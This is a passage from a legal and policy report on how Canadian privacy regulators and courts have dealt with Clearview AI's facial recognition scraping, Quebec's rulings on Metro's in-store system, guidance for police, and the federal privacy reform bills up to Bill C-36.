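The special report also contained draft guidance for all Canadian police forces, written with the provincial and territorial commissioners. The guidance said police need lawful authority and a specific, evidence-based reason to use facial recognition, and that general usefulness is not enough. It also said an officer should review a match before anyone decides to detain, investigate or charge a person. Police were to make sure suppliers had lawful authority to collect their images. This repeated, as advice, the duty that the RCMP denied having under the Act.

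### Scassa's warning, and calls for a moratorium

More than a year before the special report, Scassa called for a real discussion of whether, when and how the police should use facial recognition tools, in Radio Canada International's *Facial recognition technology; privacy questions growing* (2 March 2020). A photo caption credited to CBC, the public broadcaster, quotes her as saying that without limits on what the police can access, "we leave ourselves open to essentially a form of total surveillance".

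She also doubted that the technology would stay with the police. Clearview claimed that only registered police agencies could use its tool, but Radio Canada International reported that she was concerned these already included campus police, which she did not consider a public agency. She thought companies like Clearview would have a strong interest in serving a commercial market if one existed. Her concern about who gets access and for what is separate from the section 4 dispute, on which her March 2025 post about Clearview takes no position.

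According to CCLA's *Facial Fingerprinting*, the association's executive director, Michael Bryant, called for a moratorium in May 2019 because he considered facial recognition an illegal, warrantless search of innocent people. Therrien, by contrast, thought careful planning could make some police uses acceptable, but that others might be too harmful whatever the safeguards.

In *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Parliament's Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics made 19 recommendations, including a federal moratorium until rules were in place, according to the ICLMG.

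Police abroad now do much more with facial recognition than search stored photographs at a desk. In *Is someone watching you?*, McArthur notes that London's Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, and that US immigration officers can check a face with their phones. He argues that Canadian law offers people little protection as the technology spreads.

### Shops and the question of a no-go zone

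Shops have none of the powers that the police rely on, and private-sector privacy law normally requires them to get consent. In the title of a March 2025 post, Scassa asked whether routine facial recognition in shops was "an Emerging Privacy No-Go Zone in Canada". A no-go zone is a practice that is unlawful even if the company gets consent.

Customers often have no way of knowing what a shop's cameras do. Cadillac Fairview, a commercial property company, hid cameras in information kiosks at its shopping malls to estimate visitors' age and gender without their knowledge or consent. Philippe Dufresne, Therrien's successor, recalled the case before a parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said companies that felt they lacked the tools to deal with their problems should raise those problems with the privacy commissioners.

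British Columbia's commissioner investigated Canadian Tire stores' use of facial recognition. The report, BC OIPC's *Canadian Tire Associate Dealers’ use of facial recognition technology*, opens with an imagined shop that takes customers' fingerprints at the door. A face identifies a person much as a fingerprint does, but a camera can record it without the person noticing.

Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information has examined a shop's system in the most detail. Metro, a grocery and pharmacy chain, wanted to test facial recognition in up to ten stores to combat theft, fraud and violence. The system would compute face vectors from surveillance images of suspected repeat offenders, compare them with the faces of people entering the store, and alert staff to a match. The commission prohibited the project on 18 February 2025 (Joli-Coeur, Fine and Corosky, 2025, *Québec’s privacy regulator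 prohibits retailer’s use of facial recognition for loss prevention*).

The Metro decision depended on the Quebec consent rule that Clearview had also broken, which applies when biometrics are used to "verify or confirm" identity. Torys (2025) explains that the commission read those words broadly because privacy laws have quasi-constitutional status, rather than limiting them to checks that people are who they say they are, as when someone unlocks a phone. The commission found that the rule covered Metro's system because it recognized individuals and told them apart. This reading makes a watch list practically impossible to run, since the system has to scan everyone who comes in to find the few people on the list, and a shoplifter has every reason to refuse consent.

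The commission considered the project again on 1 April 2026 to decide whether the collection was necessary, which Quebec law requires separately. National Law Review's *The CAI's Facial Recognition Ruling* (2026) describes a demanding review, which Metro passed. The company had to show that theft was a real problem, and it estimated its losses from theft by outsiders at roughly C$30 million in 2024. It also had to show that the system served its aims, intruded as little as possible and did more good than harm. In its favour, Metro had already tried less intrusive measures, and it promised to delete the face vectors of people who matched no one on the list and to keep other records for at most 18 months.

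The commission still had serious doubts. It found the evidence of accuracy weak and warned that putting people on the list because of a police report, without a conviction, created a "presumption of guilt". One supplier "had no idea" how the system computed its face vectors because he only resold it, and another could not give error rates because the algorithm belonged to someone else. The RCMP had also trusted a supplier's account of its product, but Metro had to answer questions about the product before using it. The commission required reports every six months for two years and kept the right to change its mind.

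The 2026 decision suggests that shop systems are not a no-go zone in Quebec, because the commission accepted that one could meet a legitimate need without disproportionate harm. But the commission left the 2025 prohibition in place, and an appeal against it was still before the Court of Québec in July 2026. If the court upholds the broad reading of the consent rule, Metro will not be able to use the system lawfully, even though it has proved that it needs one.

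## Why is it so hard to make Clearview AI comply?

Clearview is based in the United States and has had no clients in Canada since July 2020, so Canadian regulators have little to threaten it with. Metro, by contrast, runs its stores in Quebec, where the province's commission can readily enforce a prohibition against it. The four commissioners' report on Clearview in February 2021 only made recommendations. The three provincial commissioners later turned these into binding orders, and Clearview challenged all three in court.

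### From recommendations to orders

On 26 April 2021 the commissioners asked Clearview whether it would follow their recommendations. It replied a month later that it would stay out of Canada for another 18 months. If it came back, it would offer an audit trail of searches and require each client to have a facial recognition policy. But it said it could not stop collecting Canadian images or delete those it had, because a photograph alone doesn't show whether the person in it was in Canada or lives there.

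Michael McEvoy, British Columbia's commissioner at the time, doubted this because of what Clearview had told a court in Illinois, where it was fighting a lawsuit. The Information & Privacy Commissioner for BC's *Order P21-08* quotes the company's own brief. Clearview had blocked all photographs geolocated in Illinois from its search results. It had also built what it called a "geofence" around the state, which meant that it would no longer compute face vectors from three kinds of image:

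- images whose metadata linked them to Illinois
- images on servers with Illinois internet addresses
- images from websites with words such as "Chicago" or "Illinois" in their web addresses

Clearview AI would also refuse to search for any uploaded photograph with Illinois metadata, and it was setting up a way for people to opt out.

In September 2021 McEvoy asked why Clearview could not do the same for British Columbia. Clearview answered that what the commissioners wanted "simply cannot be done". It said its undertaking in Illinois was only a limited one, based on "very rough proxies". McEvoy concluded that this was "not a question of cannot but rather will not".

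On 14 December 2021, British Columbia's privacy commissioner prohibited Clearview from offering its service to clients in the province. He also ordered it to make "best efforts" to stop collecting, using and disclosing images and face vectors of people in the province without their consent, and to delete those it had. Clearview had until 25 January 2022 to comply and send written proof. Alberta's and Quebec's commissioners issued similar orders that month. According to Scassa, Clearview noted that it had already suspended its Canadian operations but otherwise declined to comply, and it applied for judicial review in each province.

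Clearview was right that the proxies are rough. None of the three filters would catch a portrait that someone in Vancouver posts without location data on a site hosted in California. The Illinois measures also dealt mainly with searches and face vectors, whereas McEvoy wanted the images deleted. The brief therefore shows that Clearview could have protected some British Columbians, but not that it could "severely limit if not eliminate" its collection, as McEvoy wrote. His order doesn't depend on that claim, because it required only best efforts, with the Illinois measures as a minimum.

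### Why there is no federal order

The federal commissioner acts "largely as an ombudsman" under PIPEDA and cannot order anyone to comply, as the law firm Blakes explains in *Third Time's the Charm*. He could have asked the Federal Court for an order, as the commissioners reminded Clearview in their April 2021 letter, but he did not.

Scassa explains that an application would have been risky because the Federal Court, unlike a judge reviewing a provincial order, would hold a hearing *de novo*. It would consider the evidence and arguments afresh and owe the commissioner's findings no deference. It could have rejected the same findings that the provincial commissioners were asking judges to respect. Scassa finds it "sobering" that this procedure could upset the commissioners' efforts to work together.

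She also wonders whether the commissioner was discouraged by a "rather bruising" loss to Facebook in the Federal Court, which the Federal Court of Appeal later overturned. The commissioners' letter said that an application was generally due within a year of the report, so by February 2022, but the Federal Court did not rule for Facebook until April 2023. The commissioner was already litigating that case when the year ran out, so its difficulty may have discouraged him, but the loss came too late to explain why he missed the usual deadline.

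The commissioner took the same route against another company in 2025, when he applied to the Federal Court for an order against Aylo, the operator of Pornhub, as Torkin Manes reports. The Supreme Court of Canada scheduled the Facebook appeal for 19 March (*March Hearing Schedule*, 2026), and its docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada* listed no judgment as of September.

### Can a province regulate scraping from abroad?

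Clearview argued that Canadian privacy law did not apply to it because it did all its work in the United States. Canadian courts apply such a law to a foreign company only if the company's activities have a real and substantial connection to the jurisdiction. The commissioners had found such a connection to all four of their jurisdictions. The courts did not have to defer to the commissioners on this point, because the limits of a province's authority are a constitutional question, but they reached the same conclusion.

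In December 2024, Justice Shergill of the British Columbia Supreme Court saw nothing unfair in applying the province's law to Clearview. The judge relied on the company's choice to market its tool to police in the province and to scrape social media sites with "hundreds of thousands if not millions" of users there.

In Alberta, Clearview stressed that it took most of its images from social media sites hosted mainly outside Canada. According to Scassa, Justice Feasby found no evidence of where those sites kept their servers. Because Clearview also scraped other kinds of sites, he inferred that it had collected some images from servers in Alberta. More fundamentally, he thought that a strictly territorial test would make it impossible to protect privacy when information may be "everywhere and nowhere at once".

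The British Columbia Court of Appeal gave the fullest analysis in its ruling of 18 February 2026. Justice Iyer considered Clearview's conduct before and after July 2020 separately. Clearview offered its service in the province until then, and accepted that this was a sufficient connection at the time. But it argued that a regulator loses authority over a company that has left, since otherwise a single free trial would subject the company to the province's law forever. Justice Iyer disagreed, citing *Sharp*, a Supreme Court of Canada case about an alleged stock manipulation scheme. In that case, Quebec's securities regulator had sought five-year bans in 2017 for conduct between 2011 and 2013, although the people concerned no longer did business in Quebec.

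After July 2020, the only connection left was the scraping. Clearview relied on a 2004 Supreme Court decision about music downloads, which listed the locations of the content provider, the host server, the intermediaries and the end user as relevant factors. Justice Iyer thought these locations mattered much less now that people can upload and download from anywhere and some servers are virtual. She relied more on a case in which British Columbia's courts had found that Google does business in the province partly because its crawler gathers information there.

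Clearview said that it was indifferent to location, so any images from British Columbia were merely "incidental" to its business. Justice Iyer held that its access to the province was essential, because Clearview needed faces from all over the world and had itself said that it could not exclude British Columbia.

That step is questionable, because a company may be unable to avoid collecting something it doesn't need. Clearview could presumably sell much the same product without any British Columbian faces. The step is also hard to reconcile with McEvoy's finding that Clearview could exclude many of them. But these objections would not have helped Clearview much, because if McEvoy was right, the company was choosing to collect British Columbians' faces, which also connects it to the province.

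Justice Iyer's practical argument is stronger. If Clearview were right, any company that gathered personal information with a global crawler would be immune from the privacy laws of the places where people live. Clearview warned that the opposite ruling would bring a company under British Columbia's law for scraping one photograph of one British Columbian. She answered that this case concerned the systematic collection of billions of faces. She did not say how much scraping would be enough, so a company that collects a few thousand pages can't tell from her reasons whether it is covered.

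Clearview also objected that it could face many regulators at once. Justice Iyer again relied on *Sharp*, in which the Supreme Court accepted that several regulators may act against the same cross-border scheme.

### Are the orders workable?

Clearview argued that British Columbia's order was unnecessary, too broad and impossible to enforce. According to Scassa, Justice Shergill rejected each objection. The order was necessary because Clearview had suspended its Canadian service only temporarily. The order's phrase "best efforts" was not too vague, since courts often use it, and it implied that a perfect solution was probably impossible. Compliance was possible because Clearview had agreed to certain steps to stop collecting images and to remove them when it settled a class action in Illinois. If Clearview could not tell which images came from British Columbia, the judge wrote, this was "a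 situation of Clearview's own making".

The last point matters beyond this case because, if Clearview's indiscriminate collection of faces could excuse it from an order, companies would do better in court the more carelessly they collected data. The Court of Appeal also held that the order was enforceable and reasonable.

Justice Feasby found Alberta's order clear, specific and possible to carry out. He required Clearview to report within 50 days on its good-faith progress in ceasing to collect Albertans' images and face vectors and deleting those it held. The reporting requirement makes a "best efforts" duty easier to supervise because the company has to say what it has tried.

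A Canadian court can do little if a company with no operations in Canada ignores it. Scassa notes that even orders that survive every appeal "will still need to be made enforceable in the US".

### Where the cases stand

Clearview has asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission, known as leave, to appeal the British Columbia ruling. According to the court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), it applied on 20 April 2026 and filed its last reply on 1 June. In March 2025, a Quebec court partly granted Clearview's request to keep material in the case there confidential. That court had not decided the challenge itself when the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* appeared, some time after the February 2026 ruling.

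| | Binding order | Court ruling on it | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | December 2021 | Upheld in December 2024 and February 2026 | Leave application, undecided on 4 June 2026 |
| Alberta | December 2021 | Upheld in May 2025 | Progress report due within 50 days of the ruling |
| Quebec | December 2021 | None by early 2026 | Partial confidentiality order, March 2025 |
| Federal | None | None | No application to the Federal Court |

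In March 2025 Scassa predicted that whichever side lost in the provincial courts would seek leave to appeal to the Supreme Court. She thought the Supreme Court would be less likely to grant leave if the three provinces' courts of appeal took a similar approach. So far only British Columbia's court of appeal has ruled.

Clearview does not seem to have changed its practices in the meantime. Justice Iyer found that it had kept collecting the faces of people in British Columbia since July 2020, and it still told the court that it could not exclude the province. Its database held about 3 billion images at the time of the Canadian investigation and 30 billion by 2023. In March 2025, Scassa put the number at more than 50 billion, roughly 17 times what it was when the commissioners told Clearview to stop. She asked what it would take to make such a resistant company comply.

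Private lawsuits may put more pressure on Clearview than the orders have. In July 2025, Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal hits over Canada class action, UK fine* reported that the Federal Court of Appeal had revived a proposed Canadian class action against the company. It also reported a US settlement that gave the plaintiffs a 23 per cent stake in Clearview, worth an estimated $51.75 million, which they receive only if the company goes public or is liquidated. The remedy is odd because it gives the people whose images Clearview collected a financial interest in the company's success.

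### Protection that depends on the province

Scassa points out that if the orders survive, people in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec will have a right to have their images deleted and future collection blocked, while Canadians elsewhere will not. The bans on offering the service also apply only in those provinces. No order stops Clearview from selling its tool to a police force in Ontario, although the federal commissioner would still consider this a breach of PIPEDA.

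Scassa also has a structural concern about joint investigations. She supports them, partly because they can lead to consistent readings of similar laws. But each province's courts review that province's order, so one investigation can end in several different rulings. In her post on the Alberta judgment, she wrote that "a common front can be fractured", as happened when Justice Feasby struck out part of Alberta's consent exception on Charter grounds.

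Clearview's court challenges have had limited success so far. Every court that has ruled has agreed that Clearview is subject to the local law, that its purpose was inappropriate and that the order can stand. The courts have disagreed about the consent exception, which matters more to other companies that scrape the web than to Clearview. A Quebec judgment against the commission would be more serious, because all three orders rest on the same findings.

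Scassa adds that a province can break the common front by changing its law. An Alberta report on reforming the province's PIPA recommended better alignment, but only among Alberta's own private-sector, public-sector and health privacy laws.

### Three attempts at federal reform

Only Parliament can give the federal regulator the power to make orders. The government first proposed this in Bill C-11, introduced in 2020, but the bill died when an election was called in 2021. Therrien, then the federal commissioner, warned that the bill might have helped Clearview by weakening the rules the regulator would enforce.

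Bill C-27 followed in June 2022. It combined a new privacy law with an artificial intelligence act and a Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal, and died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, according to the law firm Gowling WLG in *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. Scassa wanted the commissioner to have order-making power, but she objected to the tribunal. She thought the commissioner's orders should be reviewed by courts with appropriate deference, "rather than second guessed" by another body. Although a company facing a large fine might reasonably want a fuller appeal than judicial review allows, a tribunal would have added another stage, and Clearview has already kept British Columbia's order in the courts for more than four years.

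The third attempt is Bill C-36, which Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for artificial intelligence, introduced on 15 June 2026. According to the law firm Fasken (2026), the bill would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a new act that is still based on consent. The regulator could issue orders and impose significant penalties, and individuals would have a wider right to sue.

The bill would give these powers to a new body instead of the privacy commissioner. This body, which DLA Piper (2026) identifies as the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada, would take over private-sector privacy, and the commissioner would keep only the public sector, including the RCMP. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* (Geist, 2026) that the bill treats privacy as "an adjunct of the AI and digital file" instead of a distinct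 right with its own institution.

Scassa's two posts on Clearview predate Bill C-36, which would meet her demand for a federal regulator that can issue orders. It might also meet her other demand, depending on how much deference the courts would owe the new commission.

Any change will take time. BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"* reports that the new commission could take up to 18 months to set up after Bill C-36 becomes law, and that PIPEDA and the privacy commissioner's role would continue in the meantime. On 26 October 2026, the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* still described PIPEDA as the existing law. Even if Parliament had passed the bill that day, the commission might not have been ready until April 2028, more than seven years after the joint findings.
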